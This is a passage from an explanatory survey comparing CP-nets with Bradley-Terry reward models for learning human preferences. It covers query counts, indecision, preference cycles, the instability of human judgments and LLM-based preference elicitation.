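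The Bradley-Terry model can fit the data perfectly even when its score doesn't measure quality. If a developer takes every chosen answer from one source and every rejected answer from another, independently of each other, the model fits exactly, but the score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is than the second to write the answer. Training pairs that use a strong model's answer as the chosen one and a weak model's as the rejected one are of this kind, so the score can reward the strong model's habits.

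A reward model that can tell more answers apart isn't necessarily more accurate. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and shrinks as the model distinguishes more of them. The other comes from disagreements that no single score can fit, such as cycles, and can grow as the model distinguishes more answers. In the paper's experiments, a middle level of detail often worked best. A more detailed model can in principle give the same scores as a simpler one, so its worse results seem to reflect a limit of training more than a limit of what scores can express.

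A CP-net can represent clinicians' and lay readers' preferences about a warning separately by making the type of reader a parent of the warning variable. A reward model can also separate them if the prompt identifies the reader. If nobody records the reader, combining the two groups' nets is also a voting problem. The advantage of the nets is that their tables for the warning show the disagreement before anyone combines them.

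### Priorities that depend on other cases

Some preferences are about how a system behaves across many cases. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who judge a decision rule by several priorities, such as saving the most lives, protecting family and treating groups fairly. They show that standard score-based models, including Bradley-Terry, assume that the verdict on a case under each priority doesn't depend on what the system does in other cases, and that the person can always choose.

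A preference for equality violates the first assumption. Suppose a system has to give two identical goods, one at a time, to Ana or Ben. Someone who wants an equal split has no fixed answer to "Who should get the first one?", because it depends on who gets the second. The reasons for choosing Ana and for choosing Ben balance exactly, so the person's answers don't reveal that they want an equal split.

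Now suppose Ana is a relative, and the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1. Only family affects their answers to single cases, so the learner concludes that Ana should get everything. The person values that result at 0.10, compared with 0.95 for an equal split. Flanigan and Si prove that even unlimited answers about single cases would not reveal the weight on equality.

A learner that treats cases separately makes another error when the target is slightly different from an equal split. If Ana should get 55% of the goods over many cases, the reasons for choosing her are slightly stronger each time, so the learner gives her everything. This is nearly the worst result under the person's own priority. The same could happen with a chatbot if someone cares more about whether it gives warnings equally to men and women than about whether it gives them.

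CP-nets have the same problem if each outcome is a single decision. They can avoid it if an outcome is the whole allocation, with one attribute for each good. The person then prefers to give the second good to Ben if Ana gets the first, and to Ana if Ben gets the first. But their preference about the first good depends in the same way on who gets the second, so the net has a cycle. The tables can also get very large, because with 20 goods, each good's table could need 524,288 rows, one for every way of allocating the other 19. Pairwise comparisons can also reveal the priority if people compare whole allocations, so the failure comes from asking about one case at a time.

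### Choices that people cannot make

The second assumption fails when someone is torn. In interviews about kidney allocation that Flanigan and Si reanalyzed, one participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 participants showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, in at least one of their three comparisons.

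Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict, in which strong reasons favor both options, from indifference, in which there is little reason to prefer either. To test how forced choices affect learning, they simulated people who weigh five features but, when undecided, flip a coin, follow their most important feature or favor the patient most like themselves. A learner that assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry choices misestimated the weights by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions lost at most 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst cases.

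Letting the simulated people report indecision made the estimated weights considerably more accurate. At a moderate level of indecision, about 25 questions brought the error in the weights below 0.05, where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, even though the forced choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Discarding the undecided answers left the error at 0.34. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the reasons on each side are either nearly balanced or weak. Asking people whether they felt conflict or indifference added almost nothing.

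These results depend on simulated people who report their indecision honestly and on a program that picks informative questions. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "undecided" to avoid thinking. Forced choices also did better in the simulations when indecision was extremely common.

CP-nets avoid part of this problem. Their questions change one attribute at a time, and in the simulated model a conflict requires at least two features that favor different options. A person can say that more years of life are better and that having dependents counts in a patient's favor without feeling torn. The conflict appears only when they have to weigh one against the other, and a CP-net can leave those two patients unranked. But an unranked pair could mean either that the person is torn or that nobody asked them to compare the two. If a person is torn between values of a single attribute,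 a standard CP-net still forces a choice, because every row of its tables must rank all of that attribute's values.

Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words and then using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons. If a description included the wish for equality, the questions could at least cover both goods together. Flanigan and Si have not yet tested this with people, and someone would have to translate each description into a formula, which there may be several reasonable ways to do.

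## How many questions each approach needs

The work of learning people's preferences depends on how many questions they answer, how much effort each answer takes, and how hard it is to find the attributes. A CP-net can be learned from surprisingly few answers, while developers usually train a reward model on tens of thousands of comparisons or more. Nearly all the theory is about the number of questions and takes the attributes as given.

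### The fewest questions that could identify a CP-net

Three yes/no attributes allow 488 different acyclic CP-nets, according to Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi's tutorial *CP-nets* (2016). In the worst case, each yes/no answer rules out at most half of the remaining nets, so eight questions are not always enough to identify one.

Alanazi and colleagues use a finer measure, the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. It is the size of the largest set of swaps for which every possible combination of answers fits some net. Within such a set, knowing the answers to all but one of the swaps doesn't help predict the last. The VC dimension matters because the number of randomly chosen examples a learner needs grows in proportion to it.

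For three yes/no attributes, the VC dimension is 7. If the preference about warnings may depend on the dose, and the preference about length may depend on both, the three tables have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 rows, and a person could fill in each row either way. No set of eight swaps allows every combination of choices. If the eight painkiller answers are points and each swap is a line between two of them, eight lines must form a closed loop somewhere. In one combination of choices, the person would prefer each point on the loop to the next, all the way around, which no consistent net allows.

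The same argument gives a VC dimension of $2^n - 1$ for acyclic nets over $n$ yes/no attributes. If each attribute can have at most $k$ parents, the VC dimension is at least

$$(n-k)\,2^k + 2^k - 1,$$

which is the largest number of table rows that such a net can have. The table gives the values for ten attributes, with the number of swap questions that a method needs, in the worst case, to be certain of the exact net.

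| Most parents per attribute | VC dimension | Swap questions for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | at least 19 | at least 20 |
| 2 | at least 35 | at least 60 |
| no limit | 1,023 | 5,120 |

Even 1,023 is a small fraction of the 523,776 pairs of outcomes. But without a limit on parents, a program may have to ask about all 5,120 possible swaps.

The worst case is a person whose preferences have no conditions at all. Suppose they have preferred the short answer in every swap so far. The table for length could still have 512 rows, one for each combination of the other nine attributes, and the single row that nobody has asked about could be an exception. Limiting the number of parents saves many questions because it rules out such isolated exceptions. But the limit may not hold for a given person, and a program that assumes it cannot fully check it without asking the questions the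 limit was meant to avoid.

### Seven questions about a painkiller

A *membership query* asks whether a person prefers one given outcome to another. Alanazi and colleagues give a method that uses membership queries about swaps to learn any tree-structured net, their term for a net in which each attribute has at most one parent. The painkiller net is an example.

The program begins with two swaps for each attribute. In one, all the other attributes have their first value, and in the other they all have their second value. For the painkiller, this takes six questions:

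| Attribute in question | The other attributes | The person prefers |
|---|---|---|
| dose | warning, short | dose |
| dose | no warning, long | dose |
| length | dose, warning | short |
| length | no dose, no warning | short |
| warning | dose, short | warning |
| warning | no dose, long | no warning |

The person's two answers agree for the dose and for length, so those attributes have no parent. They disagree for the warning, so its parent must be either the dose or length. The program then changes only one of the two candidates and asks about a long answer that gives the dose. The person still wants the warning, so length makes no difference and the dose is the parent. The program needed seven questions to learn what the person earlier stated in four sentences.

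If there are more candidates, the program changes half of them at a time, and each answer eliminates about half. The total is at most about

$$2n + e\log_2 n,$$

where $e$ is the number of arrows. Ten attributes with nine arrows, the most that a tree allows, take about 50 questions. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 20.

The method fails if an attribute has two parents. The person from the earlier example prefers a red shirt when their jacket and pants match and a white one otherwise. The program would ask about a black jacket with black pants, then a white jacket with white pants, and get "red" both times, so it would wrongly conclude that the shirt preference doesn't depend on the jacket or the pants.

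For nets with up to $k$ parents, Alanazi and colleagues therefore choose the test situations so that every combination of values of any $k$ other attributes appears at least once. With ten attributes and up to two parents, six situations per attribute are enough, for a total of 60 questions. The program then needs three or four more questions to find each arrow.

### When most attributes don't matter

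These counts grow in proportion to the number of attributes, including those the person doesn't care about. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) point out in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* that a recommender system may describe products with thousands of variables, of which only a small fraction affect anyone's preferences. The program also usually doesn't know which attributes are parents of which, so it can't just ask the person to fill in the tables.

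Their method adds a second kind of question, the *equivalence query*. The program presents a whole CP-net, and the person either confirms it or gives a pair of outcomes that the net ranks wrongly. For tree-structured nets, the method needs at most one more equivalence query than there are relevant attributes. It also needs four membership queries for each relevant attribute, plus $\log_2 n$ for each arrow. The total number of attributes, $n$, affects the count only through this logarithm.

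Suppose 10 attributes out of 1,000 matter to someone, and nine arrows connect them. Koriche and Zanuttini's method needs at most about 140 questions, counting both kinds. The version of Alanazi and colleagues' method that allows for irrelevant attributes could need nearly 4,200. Any method that uses only membership queries will need more questions as the number of irrelevant attributes grows, because it must ask about an attribute to discover that the person is indifferent to it.

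But few people could tell whether a CP-net matched all their preferences. Alanazi and colleagues consider such questions unreasonable for ordinary users and know of real applications only where a program answers them. Koriche and Zanuttini reply, in effect, that the system doesn't have to ask the user directly. It can keep its current net, watch what the user does, and treat each choice that contradicts the net as a correction. This takes no extra effort from the user, but the system makes mistakes while it learns.

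Koriche and Zanuttini prove that no efficient method can learn acyclic nets exactly from equivalence queries alone, even if every correction is a swap. So a system that watches the user also has to ask about cases it chooses, because the user may take a long time to run into the ones that matter.

### Learning from whatever comparisons exist

Companies already hold large records of choices, so collecting them would cost nothing extra. In most of these choices, the two options differ in several attributes, which makes CP-nets much harder to learn.

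An answer to a swap concerns one attribute. Given a guess at that attribute's parents, a program can find which row of the table the answer belongs to and check whether other answers in that row agree. A comparison between outcomes that differ in several attributes is less direct evidence about the tables, because to explain it, the net must contain a chain of improving flips from one outcome to the other. That chain may pass through outcomes that nobody compared and use rows from several tables, so a guess about one table changes what the others can contain.

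Checking a net against swaps takes time proportional to their number. Alanazi and colleagues cite a proof from *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (2009) that checking it against other pairs is NP-hard, even if the outcomes differ in at most two attributes and each attribute has at most two parents. The same paper gives an algorithm that works if the comparisons meet certain conditions, which swaps do. From random swaps, a program can efficiently learn a net that will probably predict most later swaps correctly. This is a weaker goal than finding the exact net, so it doesn't contradict Koriche and Zanuttini's proof. Michael and Papageorgiou later ran the first experiments on an algorithm that learns CP-nets while intruding on the user as little as possible (*An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*).

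*Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries* (Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, 2013) presents a program that learns only an approximate net but asks more natural questions. The program first asks about each attribute in general, such as whether a guitar buyer usually prefers red or gold. It then asks about random pairs of guitars and adds arrows when the general answers don't explain the choices. It always produces a consistent net, and the learned nets agreed with the originals on a high percentage of new comparisons.

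The buyers in this test were programs that answered from randomly generated CP-nets, so the test assumed that people's preferences have this form. Guerin and colleagues conjecture that most human preferences depend on three to five other attributes. If so, assuming a single parent is too optimistic. For ten attributes, the lower bound on the VC dimension is 19 with one parent, 63 with three and 191 with five.

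### How many comparisons a reward model needs

The number of comparisons a reward model needs depends on how much it has to learn. The simplest case is a score that adds up $d$ weighted attributes, as in the model by Go and colleagues. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes a logistic regression, and the standard formula for large samples gives the typical error in a predicted score gap after $N$ comparisons:

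$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{N\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the person chooses the first answer in a typical pair. For close pairs, $p$ is about 0.5 and the error is about $2\sqrt{d/N}$. Three weights then take 300 comparisons to reach an error of 0.2, which would turn a true probability of 50% into a prediction of 55%. Go and colleagues' 13 weights would take 1,300. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

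A comparison gives less information about the size of the gap between two answers when people nearly always choose the same one. If they choose the better answer 98% of the time, estimating the gap to within the same error takes about 13 times as many comparisons as it does for a close pair, although an error of that size barely changes the prediction.

Most reward models learn from text instead of a fixed list, so no simple value of $d$ describes them. Developers measure how accuracy improves with more data, as Stiennon and colleagues did. The datasets vary widely in size. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has just over 40,000, all from human annotators. Skywork's SynPref-40M (2025) has about 40 million pairs, which was practical only because AI models did most of the labeling.

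These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that CP-nets need thousands of times fewer questions. Fifty questions identify one person's preferences about one kind of decision, while a preference dataset covers many people and every subject they ask a chatbot about. The reward model also has to learn from raw text which attributes exist, and it learns trade-offs that a CP-net leaves unspecified. Some researchers have inferred a single user's profile from 32 comparisons, a number more comparable to the CP-net figures.

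The CP-net counts also hold only if people never make mistakes. Suppose the person in the medicine example answers each swap wrongly one time in ten, at random. The chance that all seven answers are right is 48%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises it to 94%, but takes 35 questions. Alanazi and colleagues adapt their tree method to missing and incorrect answers under certain assumptions. A Bradley-Terry model already allows for random error, which is part of the reason it needs more data.

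Choosing comparisons carefully can also reduce how many a reward model needs, but some methods work poorly. Christiano and colleagues asked about the clips on which several copies of their reward model disagreed most, and on some tasks this made the results worse. Cercola and colleagues estimate the model's uncertainty more directly. Their program picks the answer it currently rates highest, then a rival that is either another strong candidate or one whose chance of winning is especially uncertain. In tests on finding the minimum of a mathematical function, an equal mix of the two kinds of rival worked best. With five variables, the method reached the final accuracy of an older active method 200 questions sooner. The answers came from a formula rather than from people, so the test is weak evidence of how much human effort the method would save.

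Another option is to get more from each question. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, study which lists of answers to show people when each question covers several answers. Ranking a list of five answers settles ten pairwise comparisons, though it takes longer than choosing between two. Flanigan and Si's simulations showed that letting people say they are undecided can also reduce the number of questions needed.

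### What one question costs a person

How long a comparison takes depends heavily on what people are comparing. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only seconds to compare a pair of video clips, while Stiennon and colleagues' 65,000 comparisons of summaries took thousands of hours, which suggests minutes for each one. The 50 questions for a ten-attribute tree would take less than four minutes at four seconds each, but an hour and 40 minutes at two minutes each.

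Swaps should be easier than ordinary comparisons because the person has only one difference to think about. Alanazi and colleagues give the example of a buyer who could easily choose between laptops that differ in one feature, but may be overwhelmed when each laptop has a good feature the other lacks. Koriche and Zanuttini cite an observation from market research that people can compare options meaningfully only if they differ in very few attributes. This is plausible, but neither paper measures how much time swaps save or how many errors they prevent. Swaps can also present artificial options that few people would otherwise have to judge, such as a long answer that warns against exceeding a dose it never states.

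The best evidence about the difficulty of stating preferences comes from course registration. Several business schools use a system called Course Match, in which students enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses that go especially well or badly together. These entries are numbers rather than ceteris paribus rules, but they form the same kind of structured preference statement as a GAI-net. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment by Eric Budish and Judd Kessler in which participants made little use of these features and sometimes seemed to make outright errors. Participants were still happier with their courses than under the previous system, in which they bid points, so a preference statement can be useful even if people fill it in badly.

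Researchers later added pairwise comparisons to the Course Match form because students find them easier. This combination seems sensible because the form covers many courses quickly and the comparisons correct its mistakes. However, a long series of comparisons also becomes tiring.

In their tutorial, Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi note that researchers often call CP-nets "easy to elicit", and they question this description. They show a task in which people drew a CP-net, after a worked example, to explain a series of choices they had made. They list introspection among the methods with limitations and add that no databases of people's CP-nets existed at the time. So theorists could calculate how many questions a net needs, but had little data on whether ordinary people could state one correctly.

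### Letting a language model answer

An LLM might reduce all three burdens. A person could describe what they want in a few sentences, and the LLM could pick out the attributes and answer the detailed questions for them.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tried this in auctions where bidders want combinations of items. Each auction had six items, such as a tablet and a stylus that fits it, so a bidder might have to value 64 bundles. In the classical method, a program asks what a particular bundle is worth or whether the bidder would prefer a different one at the current prices. Huang and colleagues measured how many interactions each bidder needed before the auction reached 75% of the greatest possible total value.

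| How the program learns a bidder's preferences | Interactions needed |
|---|---|
| Classical method | 10 |
| LLM chooses among the same kinds of question | about 10 |
| LLM also estimates the value of other bundles | 4 |
| LLM also begins with an open question | 2 |

The best version needed a fifth as many interactions as the classical method, but using an LLM only to choose the questions did not reduce the number. The improvement came from guessing what the bidder had not said, and asking an open question made the guesses better. Guessing works best when an approximate estimate of the bidder's values is enough. In a longer test, a version that began with the LLM and then switched to the classical method was closer to the bidder's values for most of the process than the classical method alone, but took about ten more steps to learn them exactly.

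All 27 bidders in the study were simulated. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each bidder's tastes and answered questions based on it. The same model also guessed the bidders' preferences, so the guesses and answers may reflect the same assumptions about what a typical buyer wants. Huang and colleagues found that other LLMs assigned similar values when given the same descriptions. That supports the simulation's consistency, but it doesn't show that a person with unusual tastes would be as easy to guess. The researchers leave tests with people to future work.

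Soumalias and colleagues used an LLM in a similar way for course registration. A student writes one description, perhaps saying that they want a free day each week and that two courses cover the same material. The LLM then answers many comparisons between schedules for the student, and a separate model learns from those answers. This raised the value of the student's schedule by 19.3% compared with using the Course Match form alone. Twenty comparisons answered by the student raised it by 14.2%.

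The LLM's answers contained many errors, although every LLM tested was right more than 71% of the time. The researchers trained the preference model with a method that tolerates wrong answers, and they proved that the student's true preferences remain a best fit as long as the LLM is right more than half the time. Many mediocre answers can therefore be more useful than a few good ones, provided they require no effort from the student.

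These students were also simulated. The simulation reproduced the errors that people made on the form in the laboratory, so the starting point is realistic. The written descriptions are less realistic because a second LLM wrote them after seeing the student's true values, including which courses complemented each other. A real student would have to notice such things and remember to mention them. Shorter descriptions still worked in further tests, but the LLM wrote those with complete knowledge of the student's values too, and a real student may not have thought them through.

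An LLM can help with that by asking questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained one to find out what films a user likes. They removed details from complete user profiles one at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and trained the LLM at each step to ask the question that would recover the missing detail. It learned to start with broad subjects such as genre and move on to particular directors, and it reconstructed profiles better than it had before training.

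This helps find attributes, because the user doesn't have to think of "kind of humor" before the LLM asks about it. But an LLM had written the profiles from users' film ratings, and another LLM played the users, so the attributes to be found were ones an LLM had already put into words. The experiment could not show whether the questions would uncover something that matters to a person but is missing from the profile.

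A longer list of attributes also means more questions. Suppose an LLM proposes 40 possible attributes for answers about painkillers when a person would have named ten. The person no longer has to come up with the list, but the version of Alanazi and colleagues' tree method that allows for irrelevant attributes needs up to four questions about each of the 30 extra attributes, or up to 120 in all. If the LLM answers those questions itself, the person saves time, but the resulting rules are partly the LLM's guesses about the person's preferences.

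## Finding contradictions in what people say

A set of preferences is contradictory if it contains a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function fits them.

A sensible rule of thumb can produce a loop like this. Suppose someone judges answers about a painkiller on completeness, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever answer is better on at least two of the three.

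| Answer | Completeness | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose A beats B on completeness and clarity, B beats C on completeness and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A person may then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A without ever noticing the contradiction, because each choice looks reasonable by itself.

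### What a reward model does with a loop

The Bradley-Terry model fits its data best when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the data contain A over B, B over C and C over A once each, every answer wins once and loses once. Equal scores predict half a win in each of an answer's two comparisons, or one in total, so the model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. It would make the same predictions for someone who didn't care and tossed a coin each time. The average loss is 0.69 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two people. Asking the same questions again would, since the person with the loop would keep choosing A over B.

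Fitting the data can also turn the loop into a ranking that nobody expressed. If the data include the comparison between A and B twice and the others once, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts a 70% chance that the person prefers A to B, a 60% chance that they prefer A to C, and a 60% chance that they prefer C to B. The last two predictions contradict what the person said, and they arise only because the developer asked about one pair more often.

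Some newer models can store a loop, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026). It represents each answer by several numbers and computes a separate score for every pair, so it can predict A over B, B over C and C over A. The developer still has to decide what the LLM should write when there is a loop. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, compare two methods. One looks for a mix of answers that does well against any opposing mix, and the other repeatedly moves from the current answer toward answers people prefer to it. If the preferences in a three-answer loop are equally strong and the answers start out equally likely, both methods produce each answer a third of the time, as does ordinary RLHF. They also prove that all three methods give similar results when one score per answer comes close to fitting the preferences. Storing a loop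 may therefore not change what the LLM writes, but it lets a program find the loop and ask the person about it.

### Why an acyclic CP-net is always consistent

Boutilier and colleagues prove that acyclic nets are consistent by building a ranking that satisfies every rule. In the medicine example, the dose has no parents, so the four answers with a dose go above the four without. Within each group the dose is fixed, so only one row of the warning table applies. The answers with the better value for the warning go first, and shorter answers go above longer ones that are otherwise the same. Every improving flip leads to a higher place in the ranking, so no chain of flips can return to its start. The procedure works for any acyclic net because, until every attribute has been handled, there is always one left whose parents have all been handled already.

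This guarantee comes from the form of the net, so it doesn't show that a person's answers are consistent. If someone's answers to swaps form a loop, no acyclic net fits them all, and a learning program has to discard at least one. The program may miss the loop if it doesn't ask about every swap, and the seven-question method for the painkiller net skips five of the twelve.

Nets with cycles can contain real contradictions. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, give an example with two attributes and four rules. Applied to the painkiller, the rules are:

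- If the answer gives the dose, I prefer a warning to no warning.
- If it gives no dose, I prefer no warning to a warning.
- If it has a warning, I prefer no dose to a dose.
- If it has no warning, I prefer a dose to no dose.

The first two rules are the person's original ones. The others might come from someone who thinks that a warning should send readers to the leaflet for the dose, while an answer without a warning is useless unless it gives the dose. Each table covers every case and has one clear preference in each row. But together the rules lead in a circle:

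| Answer | Rule that applies | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| dose and warning | with a warning, leave out the dose | warning alone |
| warning alone | without a dose, leave out the warning | neither |
| neither | without a warning, give the dose | dose alone |
| dose alone | with a dose, add a warning | dose and warning |

A program can show the person these four steps and ask which one is wrong. A reward model trained on the same four choices, weighted equally, would give all four answers the same score.

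The arrows between attributes can form a loop even when the preferences between outcomes don't. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also wants meat with red wine and fish with white. The arrows between wine and food run both ways, but the preferences are consistent. The diner prefers both matching dinners to both mismatched ones, and the net doesn't rank the matching dinners against each other. No acyclic net expresses the same preferences, so a program that accepts only acyclic nets excludes this diner along with people who contradict themselves.

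Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging such attributes into one. Food and wine would become a single attribute with four values, one for each possible dinner. This works for two attributes, but the merged table grows quickly as more are added. They mention web pages on which the best way to show each component depends on how its neighbors are shown. Merging could eventually turn the whole page into a single attribute.

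### How hard it is to check a net

A program can check a small net by listing every swap and searching for a loop. With ten yes/no attributes, there are 5,120 swaps, and the search is almost instant. Thirty attributes give about a billion outcomes and 16 billion swaps, so for larger nets a program needs a method that works directly from the tables.

Goldsmith and colleagues prove that no such method is likely to be fast on every net. They study consistency testing, which asks whether a net contains any loop, and dominance testing, which asks whether a chain of improving flips leads from one given outcome to another. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can check a proposed chain by storing only the starting outcome and the current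 one, but the chain may pass through an enormous number of outcomes. The proof turns planning problems into CP-nets. An improving flip resembles an action that changes one thing when certain conditions hold, so finding a chain of flips is like finding a plan.

A program that checks a large cyclic net may have to stop early and report only that it has found no contradiction so far. Real nets may be easier to check than the worst-case nets in the proof, which contain attributes that depend on nearly all the others. Goldsmith and colleagues left open whether the problems stay as hard when each attribute has only a few parents. Boutilier and colleagues also cite a broad class of cyclic nets that a program can check efficiently.

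Even in an acyclic net, comparing two outcomes can be slow. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) gives a method for trees that runs in time proportional to the number of attributes. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) shows that the problem is already NP-hard when attributes can have three parents; the earlier proof needed six. The table covers nets with yes/no attributes. A polytree is a net that has no loops even if you ignore the direction of the arrows.

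| Type of net | Is it consistent? | Comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, at most one parent each | always | fast |
| Polytree | always | fast |
| Other acyclic nets, three or more parents allowed | always | NP-hard |
| Cyclic | PSPACE-complete to check | PSPACE-complete |

Programs can often avoid part of the search. *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (2017) gives each outcome a rank computed from the net. If the ranks of two outcomes are too close together for a chain to connect them, the program can answer "no" without searching.

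### Loops without a contradiction

A dataset can contain a loop even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model again gives all three answers equal scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to LLMs, whose repeated choices can form a loop when pooled, and gives a method for recovering the separate orderings behind them.

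Unstated context can have the same effect within one person. A judge might picture a clinician in one comparison and prefer an answer with the dose alone to one with the dose and a warning. In the next two comparisons, the judge might picture a lay reader and prefer an answer with the dose and a warning to one with neither, and an answer with neither to one with the dose alone. These choices form a loop, which disappears once the type of reader becomes a parent of the other attributes. To tell these cases from a real contradiction, a developer needs to know who made each choice, when, and with what reader in mind.

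Disagreement between judges is common in RLHF data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged every pair of answers. It counted a pair as diverging if people chose different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This happened in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

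Most of this disagreement didn't look like carelessness. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and found that differences in length played a part in 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests played a part in about a fifth, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%, respectively. Yet even when trained on every individual judgment, standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

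Experts disagree too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

Sometimes people disagree only because they had to pick one of two good answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. One of their examples is the date of the country's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them. Accepting answers at random at the participants' overall rate of 65% would produce about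 80%, so their written explanations are better evidence that they had reasons for accepting several answers.

### The same person on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions recurred in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a different order. In the larger of two studies, the 52 participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on three hard ones. Only five people never changed an answer to any of the six.

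Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these changes, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their minds more often when a model of their choices rated the two patients nearly equal. The number of attributes that differed had no clear effect, though the six questions varied too little to test this well.

Wavering on close calls can alone create loops. Suppose someone has a consistent ranking of three options but gives the opposite answer 13% of the time, independently on each comparison. About 11% of their sets of three comparisons will form a loop. If the options are exactly tied and the person guesses, 25% will. In these cases, the Bradley-Terry model correctly treats the loop as noise or near-indifference. A program should therefore repeat the questions before telling someone they have contradicted themselves.

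Judgments of chatbot answers may be less stable than the kidney choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where their first preference was slight. The researchers then tested reward models only on pairs with a strong preference.

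Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of these judgments don't express a preference. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% of these cases as *non-attitudes*, answers from people with no real view. Another 32% were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

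Inconsistency can also shift the result in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the judges gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know yet whether removing such judges improves reward models.

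### Can reward learning work despite cycles?

RLHF can fail to rank first an answer that beats every other by majority vote. Borda counting causes this failure in the example with clinicians and lay readers. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF still works well because developers usually collect only one judgment per pair. If every pair has exactly one, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by how many comparisons they won. Suppose A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. A has three wins and the others have one each, so A comes first despite the loop among the others, which tie.

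The proof is about the winner in the recorded judgments, which may not be the answer that most people prefer. In the earlier example, 60% of judges prefer the dose alone to the dose with a warning, and 60% prefer it to an answer with neither. If one randomly chosen judge decides each pair, the dose alone wins both comparisons only 36% of the time. A reward model learns from similar answers to similar prompts, which in effect gives it several judgments of the same choice, so it may again rank answers by Borda count.

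For data with several judgments per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. The dose alone would then rank first. But the vote discards the disagreement of 40% of judges, which Zhang and colleagues want reward models to keep. And when every answer is part of one even loop, the scores are still equal. So the argument helps explain how training can find a clear winner despite cycles, but it doesn't help find the contradictions.

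### Showing people what the model learned

People might correct a contradiction or wrong inference if a program showed it to them. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) proposes a system that learns from a person's behavior, draws the result as a lexicographic preference tree or a CP-net, and revises it from feedback until the person is satisfied.

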